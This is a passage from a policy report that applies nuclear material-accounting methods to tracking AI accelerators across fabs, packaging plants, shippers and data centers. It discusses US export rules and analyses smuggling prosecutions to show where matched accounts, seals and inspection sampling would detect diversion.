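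The check fails if the extra memory is never recorded. A packaging plant could buy stacks through a front company, recover them from old accelerators or use a design with a different kind of memory. The check is also less independent when one company makes the memory, fabricates the chips and packages them. Samsung does all three, and *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry business has begun making the base dies for HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. For an accelerator that Samsung produced from start to finish, inspectors would be comparing two sets of records from the same company.

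Packaging supplies can provide a third figure. In CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for accelerators, machines bond the dies and memory to a silicon layer called an interposer, which is also cut from a wafer, and then attach this to a substrate. Epoch AI assumes a memory stack covers 11 by 11 millimeters, so two dies of 814 mm² and eight stacks need an interposer of at least 2,596 mm². The formula used for dies gives about 14 interposers of that size per wafer. The plant in the example would use about 1,540 packaging wafers, and the 309 hidden packages would need 22 more.

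### Where accelerators come from in 2026

AI chips are easier to hide among logic wafers than among packages. In 2025, the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only 10 to 12 percent of advanced logic production, but about 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory and a similar share of CoWoS capacity, according to two analyses by Epoch AI. A fab could explain a thousand missing wafers as phone chips, but an unexplained shipment of high-bandwidth memory has fewer plausible uses outside AI.

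Zeng wrote in March 2026 that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, had raised its 3 nm production target to 165,000 wafers a month.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and estimates differ. Zeng gives a target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, while Epoch AI expects 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. If capacity grew steadily between Epoch AI's figures, the total for 2026 would be about 1 million wafers. An older DigiTimes forecast gives a similar figure of about 940,000 CoWoS wafers, out of 1.3 million worldwide, with the other 28 percent using similar processes. At 14 packages per wafer, 1 million wafers would supply about 14 million accelerators of the size in the example.

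Nvidia has reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 of these wafers for 2026, according to a DigiTimes figure cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Zuhair describes this as more than half of TSMC's capacity. It would be 80 to 85 percent of 1 million wafers, whereas Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share at 59 percent for 2025. Either Nvidia's share has jumped, TSMC is expanding faster than Epoch AI expected, or Nvidia will not receive everything it booked. Public estimates could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of wafers, so they cannot replace counts at the plants.

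Packaging may also become less concentrated. TrendForce reports that Intel is preparing its competing EMIB-T process for high-volume production to support customers in 2027, and that the Taiwanese companies ASE and SPIL have developed their own alternatives. Each new packaging site would need its own zone.

### A closed zone around the process line

The process line holds many of a fab's most valuable secrets, including its recipes and machine settings. The IAEA can draw a special area around a sensitive step, and a chip regime could treat the process zone the same way. Inspectors would stay outside and count the blank wafers that go in and the finished or scrapped wafers that come out. Fabs also use wafers to test their machines and may polish and reuse them, so these test wafers would need a separate account.

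The table tests this arrangement against four ways of diverting 20 wafers.

| Diversion | Gap at the edge? | What else inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes finished wafers from the line without a record | 20 wafers | Nothing more to detect the loss |
| The fab declares AI wafers as phone wafers | None | A look at the finished wafers |
| The fab declares good wafers as scrap | None | Custody of scrapped wafers until someone tests or destroys them |
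| The fab brings in blank wafers and removes finished ones by an unmonitored route | None | Checks on production inside the zone |

Mislabeled wafers may be fairly easy to spot. By the formula above, a wafer of 100 mm² phone chips has about 640 sites, ten times as many as the wafer in the example. A camera at the exit could record the size of the grid of dies without resolving the circuits. This would not work for accelerators that combine many small dies, because their wafers could look like those of ordinary products.

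The last row is the chip version of undeclared feed at an enrichment plant. Lithography machines print each layer of a design from patterned plates called masks. Inspectors could keep the masks for declared AI chips under seal between production runs without needing to see the pattern, though a fab could get around this with a second, secret set. Inspectors could also put a sealed counter on some of the lithography machines and compare the number of wafers printed with the number declared, or make unannounced visits along an agreed route.

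The zone also needs a physical inventory, but emptying the line to count the wafers would be very expensive because a wafer typically spends months in it. Many fabs move wafers automatically in closed carriers, so inspectors could instead choose carriers from a list and have the fab bring them to a window at the edge. Suppose the line should hold 13,000 wafers in 520 carriers, but 20 of the carriers are empty. If inspectors asked for 50 carriers at random, they would have an 87 percent chance of choosing at least one empty carrier. The fab would have to deliver the chosen carriers quickly, before it could refill an empty one from another carrier.

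Even a closed zone would not hide the yield from inspectors, who could calculate it from the number of wafers leaving the process zone and the number of good dies leaving the test zone. The regime could restrict who sees the figures for each design and publish only totals, but it could not verify the output without knowing the yield.

### The US foundry rule

The United States already has a rule that relies on fabs and packaging plants to measure what they make. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), often called the foundry due diligence rule. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14 nm process or a more advanced one. When a fab or packaging plant wants to export such a chip, the bureau presumes it is a controlled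 AI chip for data centers, which generally requires a license.

The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is on a list of approved companies or counts as "authorized." An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of certain countries that cooperate on export controls, has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to let the fab report on its orders.
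- The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The bureau chose these criteria because plants can check them. Customers had reasons to understate a chip's performance, contracts could forbid a fab to examine the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. A fab always knows which process it used, and it can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density. At an illustrative density of 100 million per square millimeter, the 814 mm² die has about 81 billion transistors, and a package would reach the 30 billion limit with 300 mm² of silicon.

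Counting at the package closes a gap that counting at the fab would leave. A customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company combine several of them in one package. If each of four dies had 20 billion transistors, each die would be under the limit, but the package would have 80 billion.

The rule also requires fabs to file quarterly reports listing the name and quantity of each controlled chip they sold for an authorized designer. The bureau gave fabs this duty because there are few of them and they can help verify a much larger number of designers and packagers. But the duty does not cover chips sold for approved designers, and the original list of 33 included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Alphabet, so the reports omit the largest flows of accelerators. The reports also cover only sales, while a material balance would also need wafer starts, rejects and stocks.

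Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and would have kept the status for 180 days after applying. Shortly before April 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications.

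A larger change followed on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect as an interim final rule. Most of it concerns data centers and exports of finished chips, but it also leaves some designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that which designers are affected depends on where they are located or where their ultimate parent company is headquartered.

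The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the two attestation routes are now closed if the designer or its parent is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or one of the US country groups of concern, which include China and Russia.

| Designer or parent company | January 2025 rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In one of the listed countries | Approved or authorized designer, fab's attestation, or approved packager's attestation | Approved or authorized designer only |
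| Elsewhere | The same three routes | The same three routes |

If no route is open, the plant needs a license. Under the 2025 criteria, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot become an approved or authorized designer, so its chips need a license. According to 이, smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the attestation routes. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and could lose business.

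The aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese fabs. An honest attestation cannot rule this out, because the plant can attest only to what is in the package when it leaves. For designers in the listed countries, the United States now vets the company instead of relying on the plant's transistor count.

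## Server assembly, distributors and goods in transit

After the final test, an accelerator may change hands several times before a data center switches it on. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes a chain of server manufacturer, distributor, reseller and end user. Each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Most AI chips that US companies sell abroad are also made abroad, which makes it harder for US law enforcement to notice a diversion or intervene.

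### From the packaging plant to the buyer

Accounting zones follow custody, meaning physical control. Title, or legal ownership, may pass before or after custody does, depending on the sales contract. The table shows a plausible route.

| Transfer | Who takes custody | Likely owner during the transfer | Main documents | What staff could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant to board assembler | Board assembler | Chip designer | Packing list, delivery receipt | Accelerators in trays |
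| Board assembler to server maker | Server maker | Designer or server maker | Packing list, invoice | Boards, and accelerators if heat sinks do not cover them |
| Server maker to distributor | Distributor | Server maker or distributor | Packing list, invoice | Crates, and servers if staff open the crates |
| Distributor to freight forwarder | Freight forwarder | Distributor or buyer | Air waybill or bill of lading | Crates |
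| Freight forwarder to buyer | Buyer | Distributor or buyer | Import declaration, proof of delivery | Crates on arrival, and accelerators once the servers are running |

A freight forwarder arranges transport for other companies and often stores goods on the way. The receipt for the cargo is an air waybill if it travels by air and a bill of lading if it travels by sea. Either document may describe the cargo only as "50 crates of computer equipment".

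The server maker's final test is the last good point to count accelerators, because the server is running and software can read each accelerator's serial number. The server maker can then list which accelerators are in each server and which server is in each crate. If a technician replaces a faulty board of eight accelerators after that reading, the total will still be right, but the buyer will find eight unlisted serial numbers, and eight listed ones will be missing. The reading should therefore come after the last repair, just before staff seal the crate.

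### Matching shipments with receipts

As with nuclear material, the receiver would first record the shipper's figure and then report any difference separately. For example, if a server maker sends a data center 50 servers with eight accelerators each and one accelerator is missing on arrival, the data center would record 400 accelerators and then report a difference of one.

| Date | Zone | Entry | Accelerators |
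|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Server maker | Shipment | −400 |
| March 9 | Data center | Receipt, at the shipper's figure | +400 |
| March 12 | Data center | Shipper/receiver difference | −1 |

If the data center had recorded only 399, a regulator would have seen two figures that disagreed and might have suspected a typing error. The separate entry shows that someone checked the delivery and found it one short. It also makes the shipment and receipt cancel exactly, so any pair that does not cancel indicates a mistake or a false report.

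A regulator's software could flag any reported shipment or receipt that the other party had not reported. It could also compare serial numbers to detect whether someone had swapped an accelerator in transit, even if the count was right.

The procedure gives an honest receiver a reason to check deliveries quickly. If the data center waited until its next physical inventory to look inside the servers, the missing accelerator would appear as material unaccounted for (MUF) in its own zone. A dishonest receiver could abuse the procedure by selling ten accelerators and claiming that the delivery was ten short. The rules should therefore set a deadline for reporting differences and require evidence, such as a broken seal. Inspectors could also add up each company's differences over time, and they should visit any company that keeps reporting short deliveries from several careful shippers.

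Matching finds only disagreements. If the shipper and the receiver agree on a false figure, their entries cancel as neatly as true ones.

### Sealed servers

A distributor that receives 50 sealed crates can confirm that there are 50 crates, but not that they contain 400 accelerators. It should report that it did not count the accelerators itself, much as the IAEA's reporting codes mark measurements made elsewhere. Otherwise, if three companies repeated the server maker's figure, the accounts would seem to contain four independent counts.

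Opening ten of the crates at random would reveal at least one dummy 69 percent of the time if five of the 50 servers were dummies, and opening 20 would do so 93 percent of the time. But if a single server lacked one accelerator, opening ten crates would find that server only 20 percent of the time. Distributors would also object to unpacking equipment they want to sell as new.

Numbered seals are a cheaper option. Each company would check the seals on arrival and report any that were broken or had the wrong number. If a data center later found an accelerator missing from a crate, investigators could start with the first report of a damaged seal. Without such reports, they would know only that the loss happened some time after the server maker's final test.

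According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, chip industry employees used to watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. The article calls this expensive and open to abuse. Sending an employee with every shipment would be hard to justify for ordinary sales, but seals and two matching reports would preserve part of the benefit.

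### Goods in transit

A crate in a truck or an aircraft is in neither the sender's building nor the receiver's. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state does not become responsible for nuclear material merely because the material crosses its territory. A state must send a special report if it believes that material may have been lost during an international transfer, for example because of a significant delay.

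Chip accounts would also have to assign a shipment in transit to a zone or explain why it has none. For example, a shipper has 1,000 accelerators and sends 400 of them on March 28. Everyone takes a physical inventory on March 31, and the shipment arrives on April 6.

| Treatment of transit | Shipper's books on March 31 | Goods in transit | Receiver's books on March 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shipper's zone until receipt | 1,000 | Included in the shipper's 1,000 | 0 |
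| A zone of its own | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| An unassigned account with a time limit | 600 | 400, in no zone | 0 |

If goods in transit are still counted in the shipper's zone, somebody is always answerable for them. However, the shipper's staff would find only 600 accelerators on the shelves and would have to use transport papers to prove that the rest exist. The zone would then fail the second condition for a material balance area, because the shipper could not determine its inventory. It would also be unfair to hold the shipper answerable if the buyer had chosen the freight forwarder.

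A separate transit zone would make the forwarder account for the chips, which fits the rule that zones follow custody. But the forwarder would have to count crates in trucks, ships and aircraft in several countries. A separate zone works better for a forwarder's warehouse, where goods can be checked at the doors and counted on the shelves.

An unassigned account would be the regulator's list of open shipments. A shipment would open an entry, and the matching receipt would close it. Nobody would take a physical inventory of the account, so it would have no MUF, only overdue entries. An entry still open after, for example, 14 days for air freight or 60 days for sea freight would return to the shipper's books, and the shipper would have to explain it. Baker's 2023 scheme, which allows chips to be in transit only for a limited time, would need such an account.

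Under a 14-day time limit, a thief who stole a crate on the first day would have almost two weeks before the missing crate triggered an alarm, but a shorter limit would produce false alarms whenever a flight was canceled. The number of accelerators in transit could be large. If a country received 5,000 a week and the average journey took ten days, it would average about 7,100.

The unassigned account seems best for goods while they are moving, with a zone wherever crates stop for more than a few days. Without these zones, a forwarder's depot could accumulate a large stock that nobody counts.

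### Bonded warehouses and resale

An importer can store goods in a bonded warehouse without paying duty until they leave for the domestic market. If the goods are re-exported instead, they may never appear in the import statistics of the country where they were stored, depending on how it compiles them. Accounts based on import declarations could therefore miss accelerators that had spent months in the country. It would be safer to record a receipt when the crate enters the warehouse, whatever its customs status. Bonded warehouses should be fairly easy to turn into accounting zones, because their operators already keep stock records for customs.

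Malaysia's trade ministry said that permits introduced in July 2025 cover the export, reexport, transshipment and transit of high-performance US AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The ministry was also checking whether chips that the company Speedmatrix had brought into Malaysia had later left lawfully. With matched accounts, it could start by comparing the company's receipts with its outgoing shipments, its permits and a count of the chips that remained.

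Resale inside a country is harder to follow because ownership and location can change separately.

| Event | Owner | Custody | Entry in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distributor sells servers that stay in the same warehouse | Changes | Stays the same | New owner on each accelerator's record |
| An owner moves servers to another company's data center | Stays the same | Changes | Shipment and receipt |
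| A distributor sells and delivers servers | Changes | Changes | Shipment, receipt and new owner |
| An investor buys the company that owns the servers | Stays the same, with a new parent company | Stays the same | None, unless the record names the parent company |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that also produced an early estimate of chip smuggling (CNAS 2025), proposes that companies notify the government of exports, reexports and transfers of ownership. These notices would cover both kinds of sale in the table, but not a domestic move without a sale, which would be recorded at a zone boundary. Boundary records alone would omit a sale in which the servers stay on the same shelf, so the accounts need entries for both changes of ownership and moves between zones.

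### Small buyers

A catch-all zone for small holders would spare a company with eight accelerators from keeping its own material balance, but it would hide transfers between the holders.

Suppose that 200 companies in such a zone have eight accelerators each, 1,600 in all, and 40 of them sell theirs to the same broker. The broker now has 320 accelerators at one address, but the zone still contains 1,600 and its MUF is zero. If the broker then smuggles them abroad, the next physical inventory will show a gap of 320, perhaps a year later. With separate zones, the regulator would have seen each of the 40 shipments to the broker as it happened.

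Two extra rules would limit the damage. A regulator could move any holder whose stock exceeded a threshold into its own zone, and it could have sellers report transfers within the catch-all zone as well as those that leave it. Reporting every transfer would bring back much of the paperwork the zone is meant to avoid, so the regulator might require it only for sales to dealers.

Small buyers make up little of the smuggling that has become public. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, cases involving two companies account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, while one merchant in Shenzhen had 60 and a student had six. However, large cases are more likely to attract investigators and journalists. One Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A broker could collect that many from a few dozen small buyers.

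### How many accelerators smugglers have diverted

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not say who made it. The closest match is Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Aqib Zakaria's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, and its estimate in chips is 378,000.

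Epoch AI calculated its figure in two ways. One starts with the chips that left legal supply chains, according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false allegations and failed attempts, then increases it to allow for undiscovered cases. The other starts with the Chinese black market and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. It then adds an allowance for buyers who do not use vendors.

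| Calculation | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. At 10 percent, each detected chip represents ten smuggled chips, and at 80 percent it represents only 1.25. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

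Agreement between the published estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on the CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on the same work. A mistake in the assumptions about vendors could therefore affect all three.

### Two prosecutions

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024) divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port, and transshipment through other countries. Each stage should leave an entry in someone's accounts, which a smuggler has to falsify or omit. Two US cases show where the entries would have conflicted.

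The larger case involves servers made by the US company Supermicro. The Department of Justice alleges that two defendants, working with brokers who had customers in China, had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers supposedly for that company's own use. The servers allegedly went through the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan to Southeast Asia. CFO Dive reports from the indictment that a logistics company there repackaged them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Epoch AI puts the orders at $2.5 billion, or roughly 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

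If these allegations are true, matching would have found nothing wrong with the original sale, because the Southeast Asian company did receive the servers. The conflict would have arisen when the servers left its zone, because with no outgoing shipments on record, its books would still have shown about 80,000 accelerators. Even at 700 watts each, the power draw of an H100, these would need 56 megawatts before cooling. According to the indictment, the company could neither store nor use all the servers it was buying, so comparing its books with its power supply and floor space might have exposed the scheme.

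A physical inventory could have missed the diversion. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them. Inspectors who counted stickers would have calculated a MUF of zero. To detect the dummies, they would have had to switch on a sample of the servers. Making the logistics company's warehouse an accounting zone could also have exposed the diversion. The logistics company would have reported receipts for which the Southeast Asian company had reported no shipments, unless the logistics company had also falsified its books.

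Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers had copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other servers before inspections. A database would reveal a duplicate only if both servers were listed in the accounts. A server smuggled to China would not be listed, so the copy would look like the original.

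In the other case, Alan Hao Hsu and the Houston-area company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators, according to the Department of Justice. Workers at US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan," according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). The export papers misstated the destination and described the accelerators as generic computer parts, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

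In this case, the accounts would have conflicted with the customs declarations. The seller would have reported shipping accelerators to Hao Global, but Hao Global would have declared no accelerator exports. If the company had recorded no onward shipment, a physical inventory would have found the accelerators missing. If it had invented a domestic buyer, the sale would have stayed open in the accounts because no buyer would have confirmed receipt. The invented sale would have been easier to catch in time, because the scheme lasted only about seven months and an annual inventory might have come after it ended.

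Smuggling from the United States can also distort export limits. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits a company's licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number it ships to customers for use in the United States. If a company ships 200,000 units to US customers, it may send up to 100,000 to China and Macau. If smugglers then take 10,000 of the US units abroad, the limit should fall to 95,000, but the limit calculated from shipping records will still be 100,000.

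US authorities have also secretly placed location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a false receipt without relying on either party's records, but it covers only one shipment, and anyone who repacks the servers may find it.

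### The November 2026 rule

The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. A distributor in Singapore may therefore need a license to sell servers to another company in Singapore.

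This provision requires no license if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the exporter, reexporter or transferor meets reporting requirements. Because these reports come from the sender, a regulator would also need the recipient to report what arrived in order to match shipments with receipts. The regulator would need to know about changes of ownership too, because a sale of the parent company could affect whether the next delivery qualifies.

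Some shipments were already in transit when the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule gives qualifying shipments a 30-day grace period. With an unassigned transit account, the government would have had a list of everything in transit that day and could have checked any claim that a shipment left before the deadline.

The rule also restricts remote access to chips. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not import by renting them in another country. Now a supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with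 headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers. If two linked sites each provided 500 H100s to Chinese companies, each would be below the limit at 7.9 million units, but their total would be 15.8 million. A regulator would therefore have to add up figures from several accounting zones. Chips also remain under the control when they are put into a foreign-made server, which is another reason to keep counting accelerators after server assembly.

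Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements.

The control also applies when a data center changes customers after the chips arrive. If it rented 1,000 H100s to a local university and later to a Chinese company, it would need a license for the new use. No chip would cross a boundary, so the next physical inventory would still match the books. To detect the change, inspectors would need customer contracts and records of computer use, which a material balance does not contain.

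## Data centers and repair depots

An accelerator usually spends most of its working life in one data center. It sits in a known slot and has a serial number that software can read, so it is easier to count there than in a freight depot. Repairs are harder to account for, because the unit that comes back may be a different accelerator, or the same chip on a different board.

### A data center's counting points

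A data center is an item facility, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Its counting points could follow those of a power reactor.

| Data center | Type of point | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving dock | Flow, on the boundary | Receipt of fresh fuel |
| Spares store | Inventory | Fresh fuel store |
| Installation in a server | Flow, inside the zone | Transfer to the core |
| Installed halls | Inventory | Core |
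| Removal from a server | Flow, inside the zone | Transfer to the spent fuel pond |
| Retirement store for failed and retired units | Inventory | Spent fuel pond |
| Outbound returns desk | Flow, on the boundary | Shipment of spent fuel |

Data centers are only partly comparable to power reactors. Technicians may open servers every day, while most power reactors keep the core closed between refuelings. A person could carry a failed accelerator out in a backpack, but spent fuel is too radioactive to carry by hand. An accelerator may also go out for repair and come back several times, whereas fuel mostly moves in one direction.

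The table below shows three months at a data center with 1,250 servers of eight accelerators each. The numbers are illustrative.

| Entry | Spares store | Halls | Retirement store | Whole zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 200 | 10,000 | 40 | 10,240 |
| Received at the dock | +230 | | | +230 |
| Installed | −200 | +200 | | 0 |
| Removed after a failure | | −200 | +200 | 0 |
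| Sent to a repair depot | | | −180 | −180 |
| Destroyed | | | −20 | −20 |
| Book inventory | 230 | 10,000 | 40 | 10,270 |

Separate inventory points help staff trace mistakes. If they find 9,999 accelerators in the halls and 41 in the retirement store, MUF is still zero, and somebody probably forgot to record a removal. If they find 9,999 and 40, one accelerator is missing, and the maintenance log for the halls is a good place to start.

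Staff at the dock can check only the crates and their seals. The data center can't do its own count of the chips until a technician has started the servers and software has read the serial numbers.

The serial numbers read in a zone should also be checked for duplicates. Under the IAEA's rules, two batches in the same material balance area cannot have the same identifier at the same time. If two accelerators in a zone had the same serial number, one of them would be a copy or the records would be wrong.

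Retirement could create larger flows than failure. If a data center replaced its 10,000 accelerators every five years, it would retire an average of 2,000 a year, but all 10,000 might leave within the same few weeks. The retirement store would be too small, so the operator could leave the old servers in their racks under seal until a buyer or a destruction contractor was ready. The zone should stay open until the last unit has gone. The IAEA similarly treats a plant as closed down only once the operator has permanently stopped work there and removed all nuclear material, including retained waste.

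### Campuses, shared halls and rented accelerators

Buildings that share a dock, stores and technicians could form one zone, with each building as an inventory point. If each building were its own zone, every spare part sent from the common store would have to be recorded as a shipment and a receipt. A building with its own dock and stores could be a separate zone with little extra work. A building across a public road could also be a separate zone, because accelerators moved there would leave the fenced site.

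A large zone is harder to count in one day. Suppose two buildings should hold 5,000 accelerators each, but 200 are missing from the second. If inspectors count the first building on Monday and the second on Tuesday, the operator could move 200 units into the second building overnight, and inspectors would count 5,000 in each. Inspectors could prevent this by sealing the first building's exits. They could also compare the serial numbers from both days, which would reveal the moved units unless somebody had relabeled them.

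Many companies rent space in shared halls for their own servers. Zones follow custody, so a zone's boundary in these halls depends on who can physically remove an accelerator.

| Arrangement | Who can remove an accelerator | Suggested zone |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's servers are in a locked cage, and only its own technicians enter | The tenant | The tenant's own zone |
| The tenant's servers are in an open hall, and the building's technicians do all the work | The building operator | The operator's zone, with the tenant named as owner |
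| Both companies have keys to the cage | Either company | The operator's zone, with a record of every entry to the cage |
| Customers use a cloud company's servers over the internet | The cloud company | The cloud company's zone |

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, small tenants in the same hall can together form a covered cluster even if none exceeds the threshold alone. For example, if ten tenants each had one server with eight H100s, their 80 H100s would count as one cluster. The building operator would probably have to report the chips, because the tenants might not know about one another.

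When several owners share a zone, its total can be correct even if the individual owners' accounts are wrong. If a technician repairs tenant A's server with a spare that belongs to tenant B, the zone's total stays the same, but A has one more accelerator than its account shows and B has one fewer. The record should show the transfer as a sale or a loan, because otherwise B may report a theft months later.

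Renting out computing power needs no accounting entry, even if thousands of customers use the same accelerator in a year. It can make counting harder, though, because some customers rent a whole server and control all its software, including any program that reads serial numbers. The operator would then need another way to read them, such as the separate management processor that many servers have.

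### Counting on site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that states declare their data centers, count the AI chips in them and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would then visit to check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. The paper also gives rough estimates of how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to develop.

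| Measure | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Less than 1 year |
| Inspectors check chips' identities and count them | High | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data center | High | Less than 2 years |

These ratings assume that governments strongly support an agreement. The study expects political trouble over access for foreign inspectors, not technical trouble with counting.

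*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also concludes that existing methods can establish what equipment a data center contains. Harack and colleagues are less worried about access, because they think inspectors using only their senses would see little beyond the building's layout, the equipment and its connections, and would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. Armed forces might disagree, because they may not want a rival to know where their chips are, a problem the study also discusses.

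Their main concern is the number of chips. With millions already in use, they consider frequent full inspections infeasible and would reserve inspectors for three jobs:

- checking all the equipment in a data center at the start
- returning to check small parts of it after maintenance or when another state asks for an inspection
- making random visits

A rough calculation supports them. If two inspectors need 20 minutes to open a server, read eight serial numbers and close it again, the 1,250 servers in the example would take them about 420 hours. Checking 10 million accelerators worldwide would take about 230 such pairs a year of full-time work. That might be acceptable once, but not every few months. The estimate also leaves out travel and disruption to customers' work.

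Samples are much cheaper, but their size depends on how small a loss they should detect. Suppose inspectors want to notice if 17 H100s are missing, just enough to form a covered cluster elsewhere. If they check a share p of all the slots at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − p)¹⁷

For a 95 percent chance, p has to be about 16 percent, or 1,600 of the 10,000 slots. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, the same percentage would be 16,000.

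That formula assumes inspectors choose each slot separately. They would probably save time by choosing whole servers and reading all eight slots in each. If the 17 missing accelerators came from three servers, checking 16 percent of the servers would find a gap only 41 percent of the time. But a server with no accelerators is easier to spot in other ways, because it weighs less and uses very little power.

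The IAEA groups similar items and plans a sample for each group. A data center's three inventory points would be natural groups. Inspectors could check all 40 units in the retirement store and a sample of the units in the halls. A dummy would be hardest to notice in the retirement store because nobody expects the units there to work.

### What a count can establish

Much of the checking can happen without opening a server, but each method leaves a gap.

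| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting servers | Whether a whole server is missing | Accelerators missing from inside |
| Reading serial numbers by software | Which accelerators the server lists | False entries from altered software |
| Measuring power during a test | Roughly how many accelerators are working | Which ones they are |
| Opening the server and reading labels | Whether a unit with the right label is in each slot | A label on the wrong unit or a dummy |
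| Running a set calculation | Whether the server is as fast as it should be | Which accelerators did the work |

The last check works only if inspectors first disconnect the server from the network. Otherwise, the operator could hide a missing accelerator by sending part of the work to another server. Inspectors would also need to know the server's normal speed to within a few percent, because a server with seven accelerators instead of eight would take about 14 percent longer to finish a calculation that uses all of them.

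Even opening the accelerator would not fully verify the chip inside. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip matches its design without destroying it, or that two chips are identical. This is a serious problem for agreements that rely on security features inside the chip, but less of one for a material balance, which needs only the model, identity and location of each unit.

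### Seals, cameras and power readings

Seals can limit a recount to the servers that somebody has opened. The IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The example data center would need 1,250 seals, one per server, so a few dozen sites of this size would need more seals than the IAEA uses now.

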